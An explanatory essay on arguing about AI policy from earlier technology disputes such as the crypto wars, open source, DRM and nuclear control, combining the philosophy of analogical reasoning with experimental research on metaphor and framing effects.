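# Arguing about AI policy from earlier technology fights: where the comparisons hold and where they mislead

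## What it means to argue from an earlier technology fight

People arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) policy often reason from an earlier dispute over technology. Someone who remembers the American fight over encryption in the 1990s may expect limits on AI models to fail the way limits on encryption software did. Someone who works on arms control may look for the AI counterpart of enriched uranium. Much of this reasoning draws on five disputes: encryption, open-source software, copy protection for music and films, the moderation of social media, and the spread of nuclear weapons. People who draw on them bring along assumptions about who is dangerous, what anyone can control and which side turned out to be right. Assumptions that were true in the earlier dispute can be false for AI.

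Alec Muffett, a security engineer who started in computing in 1985, drew on three of the five in one short essay, *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* (30 January 2025). He was answering *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute, on how developers could prevent the theft of their most capable models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. RAND expected protecting weights to become more important as models improved, but Muffett replied that it would become less important. He wrote that people his age had seen this before, with attempts to control Unix source code, the spread of cryptography, and ripped music and films.

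Muffett works through only the Unix case in detail. AT&T owned Unix, the operating system that university computers ran. Universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under severe legal restrictions. People largely ignored the restrictions and copied and hoarded the code. This went on from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, a free system whose code anyone could read and reuse, became a credible replacement. The commercial vendors reacted a decade too late, and most of their systems died out. Muffett concludes that the way to compete is to give the work away and keep innovating faster than everyone else, and that a company that relies on politicians and lawyers to protect its lead will lose it.

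He refers readers to Wikipedia for cryptography and ripped films, so they have to remember for themselves that governments could not stop encryption software from crossing borders and that studios could not withdraw a film once somebody had copied it. Unix is supposed to show that closed developers lose to open ones, cryptography that states cannot stop a technology from spreading, and ripped films that a single leak is enough to make it impossible to withdraw. These are separate claims, and any one of them could hold for AI while the other two fail.

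The Unix claim is the easiest to check, nearly two years on. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) covers the major models whose weights anyone may download, and counts the days between each one's release and the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. DeepSeek-R1, released in the same month as Muffett's essay, was 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best such model in December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The lag shows no clear trend, since Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024 and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. Open models have stayed close to proprietary ones but have not overtaken them, whereas Linux did overtake Unix.

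A lead of a few months gives a business little protection, so the record supports Muffett on that point. But RAND was worried about theft and misuse, while the Unix story is about market share. Nobody feared that someone would use a stolen copy of Unix to build a weapon. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage accepts much of the pessimism about security, including the point that an attacker needs to succeed only once, but still thinks that weights are worth trying to protect.

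### Inherited frames

An inherited frame is a set of assumptions about actors, dangers and remedies that people carry over from an earlier technology fight to a new one. In Muffett's essay, the actors are clever people who share code and vendors who hide behind lawyers. The danger is falling behind by staying closed, and the remedy is openness. Hardly any of this comes from looking at AI. The essay's only evidence about AI is that, in less than two years, the world went from the first leak of a big company's proprietary model to hobbyists running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs.

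People can also inherit a frame from earlier fights over the same technology. R Street's *What are the Crypto Wars?* (2021) describes how high-profile events since the 1990s narrowed the American encryption debate to a "limiting binary" of privacy versus security.

A metaphor is narrower than an argument from an earlier technology fight. Someone who calls AI a black box is saying that it is opaque, but nothing about who fought whom or who won. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) uses "foundational metaphor" for one so embedded in policy that people may stop noticing it is a metaphor. Its example is "cyberspace". The US military treated the internet as another domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and space, which expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Frames can become embedded in policy in the same way.

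A legal precedent, unlike a frame, has formal authority, and lawyers argue openly about whether it fits. Some American courts treated encryption source code as protected speech in the 1990s, which raises the question of whether model weights are speech too. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, answered that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for machines. Muffett replied in a blog post with the same title plus the word "Poppycock". His only argument was a prediction that people would print model weights on T-shirts by 2026, a joking reference to activists who wore a few lines of encryption code on their shirts to mock the export rules. At ten thousand numbers a shirt, a 671-billion-parameter model would need about 67 million shirts. The post recalled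 the earlier win over encryption but did not address Rozenshtein's distinction.

Historical case studies are harder to tell apart from frames, because both use the past to advise the present, but a case study can conclude that the comparison fails. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record, and finds that many of them use it to identify what will not carry over or should not be repeated. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers could not rely on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety work. Someone arguing from an inherited frame has settled on the lesson before looking at the case. A careful study can easily become a frame too, if readers repeat its lesson without the conditions attached to it.

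### The five fights

The crypto wars were about who could sell and use strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. The US government restricted exports of encryption as if it were a munition, and, as Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* recounts, the National Security Agency tried to introduce the Clipper chip, which would have given the authorities access to encrypted communications. Technology companies and privacy advocates fought both. By the end of the 1990s policymakers had endorsed strong encryption, and the winning side had two slogans, that nobody can contain code and that a back door for the police is a back door for criminals. New America's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015) offered that history as a guide when the dispute resumed. Not all of today's encryption advocates agree. In Signal's *NDSS Keynote*, a speaker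 from the messaging service told security researchers that they could not simply repeat the strategy of the 1990s.

The open-source fight was between programmers who wanted to read, change and share the software they used and companies that kept their source code secret. Closed software still sells, but most of the software people run now depends on openly shared code, and the slogan is that openness wins. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) applied this slogan to AI, arguing that if the release of models is restricted, only groups rich enough to train the most powerful ones or unscrupulous enough to steal them will have them.

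Digital rights management (DRM) puts technical locks on songs, films and books. Record companies and studios wanted the locks, but hackers, file-sharers and many paying customers did not. The big online music shops had dropped them from downloads by about 2009, though films and e-books still have them. People remember that once someone shares a cracked copy, others can use it without the lock, which then inconveniences only paying customers.

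The fight over social media moderation has not ended. Governments, campaigners and users have pressed the platforms to take down more posts, or fewer, and have argued over who should be held responsible for the harm. The usual lesson is that society acted too late. Schneier on Security's *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* says society made "the wrong decisions back then", and Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* warns that AI leaves no time to learn that slowly again. People who think the platforms censored too much draw nearly the opposite lesson.

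The nuclear fight was over which states could have the bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Later the two superpowers found a shared interest in keeping the weapon from other states, which made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. The treaty has worked better than the Baruch Plan did, although a few states have built weapons outside it. The slogan taken from this fight is to control the weapon by controlling the material. In AI proposals, advanced chips take the place of uranium, and some writers want a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

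These slogans cannot all be right about AI. The encryption and DRM slogans imply that control is hopeless, while the nuclear one implies that control can work if governments pick the right input to restrict.

### The AI terms these arguments depend on

Much of the disagreement is about who holds the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller scale, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to ones whose weights, data and code are free for any use. Most models that the press calls "open source" are not fully open on this scale, because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data.

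The same model can move along the scale. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled Kimi K3 as a hosted model in July 2026 and within three days had to stop taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company planned to release the weights later that month so that other organisations could run the model on their own machines.

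Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Download sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but a determined person will find another copy. The developer also cannot see how people use the model or make them install a fix, whereas the provider of a hosted model can fix it for everyone at once. Attackers could still steal a hosted model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would stop the best-resourced attackers.

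A safeguard is training or filtering meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on extra data. A hospital might use it to make a model better at medical notes, but an attacker who has the model's weights can use it to remove the safeguards. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards, according to Tse and colleagues. One defence is to remove harmful material from the original training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted tampering ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken some useful abilities.

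Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a rival copy part of a hosted model's ability without access to its weights.

Unlike the software in most earlier fights, AI depends on large amounts of computing power, or compute. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Running them also takes hardware, so Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That can be true even though Muffett's hobbyists use $1,500 PCs, because getting answers for one patient user takes far less compute than fine-tuning a very large model or serving it to thousands.

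All of this affects what regulators call marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge already allow. The measure is awkward to rely on because a series of releases that each add little risk can add a lot in total.

### Where comparisons enter policymaking

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works ("autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). Most compare AI with a thing and few with a fight over technology, though "critical strategic asset", modelled on nuclear weapons, comes close.

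He finds that analogies play a role in five stages of policymaking. The first is innovation. Engineers who thought of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" kept supporting it after General Motors cancelled its EV1, while Soviet ideologues who rejected any likeness between man and machine held back their country's AI research. The second is the study of a technology's effects, where the choice of terms influences which disciplines take part and what tools they use. The third is the regulatory agenda. Campaigners who emphasized gruesome injuries helped to get blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines banned, but had less success with "killer robots".

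The fourth stage is the policymaking process. Officials who think of AI as a product reach for product-safety law, which can miss risks that arise while a developer is still building the model. Calling for an "IAEA for AI" also shapes this stage, because the name suggests which problems need a world body and whether states could create one. The last stage is legislation and the courts. Artists suing the makers of image generators call the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others compare them to an inspector who measures every painting and keeps none. If judges accept the first description, the copyright claim looks much stronger.

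Most of this evidence consists of examples, which cannot show how much difference an analogy made. Maas describes only one experiment at the policymaking stage, and it found a limited effect. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses. Those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, but most of them still chose law and order.

Of Maas's cases, the closest to the five fights concerns the release of AI models that people could misuse. Some researchers call AI an open science, in which they should share findings whatever the risk. Others compare it with cybersecurity, where publishing a flaw has usually helped defenders because the software's maker can then repair it. Maas doubts that either comparison gets the balance between attack and defence right for AI, because some of the weaknesses a model can exploit are in people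 and institutions, which are much harder to fix.

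## What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak

An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a case people want to know about, the target. The source has certain features, F, and an outcome, G. The target also has F, so it probably has G. In Muffett's argument from Unix, the source is the Unix business and the target is AI. F is that people copy the technology whatever its owners' lawyers say, and G is that the owners lose their market.

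An argument can follow this schema, start from true premises and still reach a false conclusion. John Norton, a philosopher of science, gives examples in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Whales resemble fish in many ways, but they do not have gills or lay eggs. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light waves did too. They called this medium the ether, an idea most physicists gave up after Einstein introduced relativity. Logic textbooks warn against "false analogy", but Norton doubts the warning would have helped a physicist of the time, because the comparison with sound looks false only to someone who already knows that light needs no medium.

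An analogy's strength also depends on how much the conclusion claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) separates arguments meant to show that something is probable from arguments meant to show only that it deserves investigation. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable to think" other planets had inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, found this argument suggestive because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill rejected it because people knew too little about the planets. Arguments about AI policy usually claim more than Reid did. For example, someone who says that controls on AI will fail because controls on encryption failed is making a prediction, not just proposing a topic for research.

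According to the literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, a metaphor or analogy cannot, in some sense, be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for descriptions such as "AI is a tool", but it does not apply to predictions based on an analogy, which can be false.

### Why counting likenesses does not settle the matter

Counting shared properties is a poor way to judge an analogy. Mill thought that if two things agreed in nine of their ten known properties, there was a 0.9 probability that they would agree in the next one. But nobody can say how many properties a thing has, and the ratio depends on how they are counted. "Orbits the sun" and "gets its light from the sun" could be one likeness or two. The known properties are also not a random sample, because the person making the argument lists likenesses and the critic lists differences.

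Some similarities also do nothing to strengthen an analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody infers that congruent line segments do. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, notes that the number 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Yet "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", because all that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first.

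Judges have to decide which similarities matter when they apply a precedent to a new case. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would hurt someone, and the drinker had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift is much more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, but the courts treated the lift like the ginger beer because in both cases the victim could not have checked for the danger.

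### What connects the features to the outcome

Suppose a new drug relieves pain in mice, and a researcher wants to know whether it will do the same in people. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse analyzed such arguments by setting the two cases side by side, using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the source (here, mice) and the target (people), and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but still unknown for the target, and the argument's conclusion always comes from this group.

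| Mice | People | Part of the analogy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nerve cells have a receptor that the drug binds to | Nerve cells have the same receptor | Positive |
| The body clears the drug in one hour | The body clears the drug in four hours | Negative |
| Fur and a tail | Neither | Negative |
| Binding to the receptor dampens pain signals | Not yet known | Neutral |
| The drug relieves pain | Not yet known | Neutral (the conclusion) |

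Each row of the table shows how alike mice and people are, while the first column shows what causes what in a mouse. Hesse thought that a good argument depended on these causal relations. Her causal condition is that the shared features must be causally related to the outcome in the source, with no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. The receptor meets this condition, but a shared feature such as having four limbs would not, because limbs have nothing to do with how the drug works.

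Hesse added that the differences must not include anything essential to the source. If the researcher found that human nerve cells lacked the receptor, that one difference would defeat the argument, however many anatomical similarities remained.

Paul Bartha, who has proposed a rival account, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Hesse's conditions are on the right track but a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve shared properties and the attraction to pointed metal, but the prediction was worth testing and proved correct.

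It is also hard to say what counts as "essential" without knowing the conclusion. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid, then discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, can turn into work. Hesse thought this made the analogy unacceptable. But while the difference matters a great deal in designing a steam engine, it hardly matters in calculating how fast a wall loses heat, because none of that heat is doing work.

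The psychologist Gentner asked how people decide what to carry over from one case to the other. In her structure-mapping theory, they drop the attributes of individual objects and keep the relations between objects. They favour relations that belong to a connected system, a rule she calls the systematicity principle. When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they do not conclude that the nucleus is yellow. They also ignore the fact that the sun is hotter than the planets, even though "hotter than" is a relation, because nothing else in the comparison depends on it. They do keep the fact that the sun is heavier, because it helps explain why the planets revolve around it. The pull between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/R², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and R is the distance between them. Each body's acceleration is that pull divided by its own mass, so the lighter body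 accelerates more and revolves around the heavier one. For the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the formula for the pull, and the rest of the system stays the same.

In the drug example, the researcher who reasons this way ignores the fur and carries over a causal chain: the drug binds to the receptor, the binding dampens the signals, and the weaker signals mean less pain. The researcher infers pain relief because it is the last link in that chain. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) still defines analogy by a shared system of relations, and says that analogies prompt people to project inferences from one case to the other. An inherited frame has the same kind of structure because a causal story connects its actors, danger and remedy.

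But a well-connected analogy can still be false. Gentner asked people to explain in writing comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", and they rated as most apt the ones for which they had written the most about relations. This is evidence about which analogies people find satisfying, and Gentner says that whether to accept an analogy's conclusions is a separate matter.

### The determining relation

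Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, sets two requirements for an argument from analogy. The first, prior association, requires the arguer to state a clear connection between the source's features and its outcome. The connection can be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a statistical correlation. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that there be no compelling reason to rule out the same kind of connection in the target.

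For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, which suggests by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges add up to the same length. To test the analogy, Bartha advises writing out the proof for rectangles and ignoring how much boxes look like them. If the sides are x and y, and x + y = c, the area is x(c − x). Its derivative, c − 2x, is zero when x = c/2, so the sides are equal. The proof uses a formula for area, a fixed perimeter and a theorem about maximum values. Boxes have counterparts of all three, so the conjecture about the cube is a good one. We can see this without knowing the general theorem for any number of dimensions.

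Bartha uses the term "critical factors" for the parts that the connection depends on. An argument passes his test if at least one critical factor is known to have a counterpart in the target and none is known to be missing there. For the drug, the critical factors are that it reaches the nerve cells, that the receptor is present, and that binding to it dampens pain signals. The table shows that people have the receptor and rules out neither of the other factors, so the argument passes. This makes the conclusion plausible enough to test, but it does not justify prescribing the drug.

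The whale argument fails this test, though it meets the simpler requirement of a causal link, because living under water has something to do with having gills. Fish need gills because they take their oxygen from the water, but whales come to the surface to breathe.

The determining relation is the causal or logical link that made the lesson true in the source and that must also exist in the target. Including it makes the schema more demanding. In the source, F led to G through a particular link. If the target also has F, the same link holds there, and nothing in the target blocks it, then the target will probably have G.

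The longer schema shows a gap in Muffett's Unix argument, where F is the copying and G is the vendors' loss of their market. The vendors survived about two decades of copying and lost their market only after Linux arrived as a free replacement, so the free replacement, rather than the copying, led to G.

Computer scientists have tried to make the idea exact. Todd Davies and Stuart Russell proposed in 1987 that a sound analogy rests on a determination rule, a statement that certain factors fix the outcome. For a used car, the rule might be:

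value = f(year, make, mileage, condition, colour, accident history)

If six factors determine a car's value, and two cars agree on all six, then when one is worth $8,000 the other must be too. This is a deduction. The buyer doesn't need to know how the factors determine the value, only that they do, though someone has to find out the first car's price. But people who argue from analogy rarely have such a rule, and establishing one is at least as hard as justifying the original argument.

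In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects too. He based this guess on a striking correlation, without knowing everything that determines whether a drug relieves pain. The analogy gave researchers a reason to test meperidine as a painkiller, but the evidence that it worked came from tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people.

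### Differences that weaken a conclusion and differences that strengthen it

Many differences between two cases don't weaken an analogy between them, though critics often list differences as if each one did. Schaumann's main clue that meperidine might relieve pain was that it made mice curve their tails. People have no tails, but that had no bearing on whether the drug would relieve their pain.

Other differences make the conclusion more likely. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay argued that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars is freezing today, but three and a half billion years ago it was warmer, and so less like Antarctica. Cold makes life harder, so if microbes can survive in Antarctica, the case for life is stronger for the warmer, ancient Mars than for Mars today. Gentner's systematicity principle would give the opposite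 ranking, because present-day Mars matches Antarctica in one more connected respect, and the principle doesn't distinguish shared factors that help the outcome from those that hinder it.

The same thing can happen with the drug. In the table, mice clear it in one hour and people in four. If it relieves pain in mice even though they clear it so quickly, it has a better chance of working in people, where it stays longer. But if the researcher had wanted to show that the drug is safe, the same difference would weaken the argument, because a dose that did a mouse no harm could build up in a person.

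The strength of a comparison therefore depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Physicists in the 1930s modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. The model predicted that a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. Uranium-238 comes to 92²/238, or about 36, which is close enough to the limit to explain why it is prone to split. But the model predicted the energy levels of nuclei poorly.

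### Whether there are any rules at all

Norton thinks the search for general rules is a mistake. Whenever philosophers find a bad analogy that their rule allows, they add a condition, and then they find another bad analogy and have to add one more. Bartha's account is the best developed that Norton has found, but it still leaves the weighing of likenesses and differences to judgement at crucial points. On Norton's material theory, a fact about the two cases justifies an analogical inference. He calls this the fact of analogy, and investigators have to establish it case by case.

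Norton's main example is Galileo, who in 1610 saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. The points grew and then joined the lit part, just as sunlight on Earth reaches mountain peaks before it reaches the plains. Galileo concluded that the moon had mountains, and he used simple geometry to estimate that the tallest was about four miles high. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows in the same way on the moon and on Earth. Once Galileo had that fact, the Earth was only a convenient illustration. Norton says Galileo could just as well have used a person's head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

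The moon also has large, dry depressions that resemble the Earth's seas. Anyone who inferred seas from them was comparing the same two bodies as Galileo, but had no fact connecting depressions with water on the moon.

In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, a reply to a draft of Norton's book, Bartha (2020) concedes that no universal rule exists and says he never meant to offer one. He objects that people often argue well from an analogy before they know any fact that covers both cases, which Norton calls the fact of analogy. Some nineteenth-century physicists guessed that atoms produce light of particular frequencies in the way that a tuning fork produces sound. They had no independent evidence for this, so on Norton's theory the inference was unjustified. But it gave them something to check, which was whether the frequencies stood in whole-number ratios. The idea eventually failed, but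 Bartha still thinks it was reasonable to pursue. He also complains that Norton tells people to find the fact of analogy without helping them look for it. In *Material Theory Responses*, Norton restates his position that any general pattern of inference works only where the facts suit it, and that whether they do is itself a factual question.

Bartha and Norton disagree less about policy arguments than about physics. Bartha defends analogies at an early stage of inquiry, when the aim is to find ideas worth testing. Analogies are most common at that stage because, as Kenny Easwaran observes in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, people typically use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. AI policy is such a field, and Norton's theory allows anyone to take a hypothesis from the crypto wars and investigate it. But a person who tells a legislature that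 a law will fail because an earlier one did is doing more than proposing a hypothesis. It is then fair to demand, as Norton does, that the person name the fact that makes the two cases alike and give evidence that it holds for AI.

Sometimes the fact that two cases share is easy to state. For example, nobody can recall a file once thousands of strangers have copies, whether it contains a film or model weights. Someone who can show this needs the history of film piracy only as an illustration. But this fact is not enough to support the harder claims about what follows from the copying, such as how much harm the strangers can do and whether anyone can stop them.

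## Why familiar fights shape judgement

People seldom work out a determining relation before they argue from an earlier fight. A resemblance is often enough, even an irrelevant one. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 42 political science students how to resolve an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small neighbour. Some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War. Refugees fled in boxcars, the president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt, and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Another version had reminders of the Vietnam War. The refugees fled in small boats, the president came from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson, and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state during that war.

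None of these details had any bearing on what to do, but the students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful action. That version called to mind Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. Most people take Munich as a lesson against giving way, while Vietnam is usually taken as a lesson against getting involved.

Experienced people made the same mistake. Gilovich also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate made-up players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. But these samples are tiny. The 42 students were divided among the versions, so at most about twenty read each one, and experiments that small give a poor estimate of an effect's size.

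### Crime as a beast or a virus

Later experiments used far more people, but most tested metaphors instead of historical cases. In one that Maas cites in his survey of AI analogies, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions had the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest proposed social reform.

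Four more experiments tested how this worked. A single word, "beast" or "virus", in the opening sentence was enough to produce the difference. Thinking of a synonym for the word before reading a neutral report had no effect, so the word apparently had to describe crime. The metaphor also influenced which subject people chose to investigate before giving advice, but not when it came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what they read after it.

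In the first experiment, only 3% of participants picked out the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a follow-up by the same pair, found that the metaphor affected even people who could not remember it.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", so they could tell whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had influenced people. They also wrote a version without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might reinforce either metaphor. They found no effect of the metaphor in any experiment, including the last, which had 1,026 participants. Reading about crime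 did change people's preferences, whichever word they had read. In the first American experiment, the average preference for enforcement rose from 0.75 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that public opinion had shifted. In 2011 people had rated neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the five policies on offer, as leaning towards enforcement, at 59 out of 100, but by 2014 the rating had fallen to 37, on the side of reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the largest of the 2014 experiments with a new one of their own and counted neighbourhood watch as reform. In the combined data, 34.0% of the beast group chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of the virus group.

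The reclassified data is weak evidence because the result depends on how one ambiguous option is counted. Under the old classification, the same data showed the opposite effect, with the virus metaphor making people keener on enforcement. A gap of 34.0% to 29.6% among 876 people would also arise by chance about one time in six, though it reached statistical significance in a model that adjusted for things like sex, age and politics. A further experiment is more convincing because it offered only two options, street patrols or education, and neither was ambiguous. In that experiment, 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group.

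| Year | Source | What people did | Answers counted | "Beast": enforcement | "Virus": enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | Thibodeau and Boroditsky | Proposed a solution; several metaphorical words | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011 | Thibodeau and Boroditsky | Proposed a solution; one metaphorical word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011 | Thibodeau and Boroditsky | Gave a synonym first, then read a neutral report | 220 | 64% | 65% |
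| 2011 | Thibodeau and Boroditsky | Chose a subject to investigate; metaphor first | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011 | Thibodeau and Boroditsky | Chose a subject to investigate; metaphor last | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| 2014 | Steen and colleagues, largest experiment | Ranked five policies (first choice shown) | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015 | Thibodeau and Boroditsky | Chose between two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

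In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had stressed that the metaphor made more difference (18 to 22 percentage points) than party did (8 or 9). But in the two-option experiment, the metaphor moved people by under 8 points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22.

A German replication, Christmann and Göhring's *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016), was inconclusive. About a quarter of its 115 participants proposed enforcement and reform in equal measure. When those people were excluded, the beast group favoured enforcement more, but the result was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. When Christmann and Göhring counted the mixed answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

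### How large the effect is

The crime studies are a small part of the research on framing. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments with a total of 34,783 participants. (Burgers also worked on the failed replication.) The overall effect, measured by Cohen's d, was 0.11. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At 0.11, if one person reads a political message with a metaphor and another reads a plain version, the first will lean further toward the view the metaphor supports about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

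The effect size (d) was only 0.04 for metaphorical words alone, but 0.22 for what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts, where the comparison shapes the whole message. For example, a news story can treat an election as a game by concentrating on who is ahead, without using any sporting words. An inherited frame is more like this than like the single word "beast", so 0.22 is probably the better guide. But a story about who is ahead also gives readers different facts from a story about the candidates' policies, and those facts may cause some of the effect. Brugman and colleagues found no significant effect on what people intended to do. Studies in journals also reported larger effects than dissertations and conference papers (0.13 against 0.05), which may be because weak results are less likely to reach a journal.

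Research on political framing in general finds somewhat larger effects. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, analysed 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects when people met competing frames, and negligible effects on behaviour. Policy debates nearly always involve competing frames. A legislator who hears from one witness that AI is like encryption will probably hear from another that it is like plutonium.

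Experiments may also use metaphors that are too mild. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that metaphors in real political language were typically more negative and extreme than those in experiments.

Only a few experiments test historical analogies themselves. *When History seems to repeat itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) used two with opposite lessons, the harsh Versailles Treaty of 1919 and the conciliatory Munich Agreement. Results varied from study to study. In the pooled data, the analogies shifted people's predictions by only 0.08 standard deviations, but by 0.24 among people who knew less than average about the situation they were judging. Few people know much about AI policy, so analogies may influence their judgement more there than on familiar subjects like crime.

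### Metaphors for AI

The metaphors people use for AI are associated with their attitudes toward it. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, sorted them into 20 groups, and scored each for how human, warm and competent it made AI seem. Together, the groups and scores accounted for 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18% of the variation in how willing they were to use it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. Over the survey period, scores for how human AI seemed rose by 34%, and scores for warmth rose by 41%.

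This is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way. An illustrator may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it after a company trained a model on her drawings. Trust is also different from a policy preference, since someone can trust a chatbot and still want the government to license it.

In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) used 685 metaphors from a linguistic database and 82 earlier studies to identify 49 recurring frames that analysts can look for in debates about AI policy. He thinks the AI "race" metaphor, for example, draws attention to speed and away from safety. That is plausible, but he didn't test anything on readers, so the list of frames can't confirm it. Stone also calls metaphors "highly persuasive", which is hard to reconcile with the small effects that Brugman and colleagues found.

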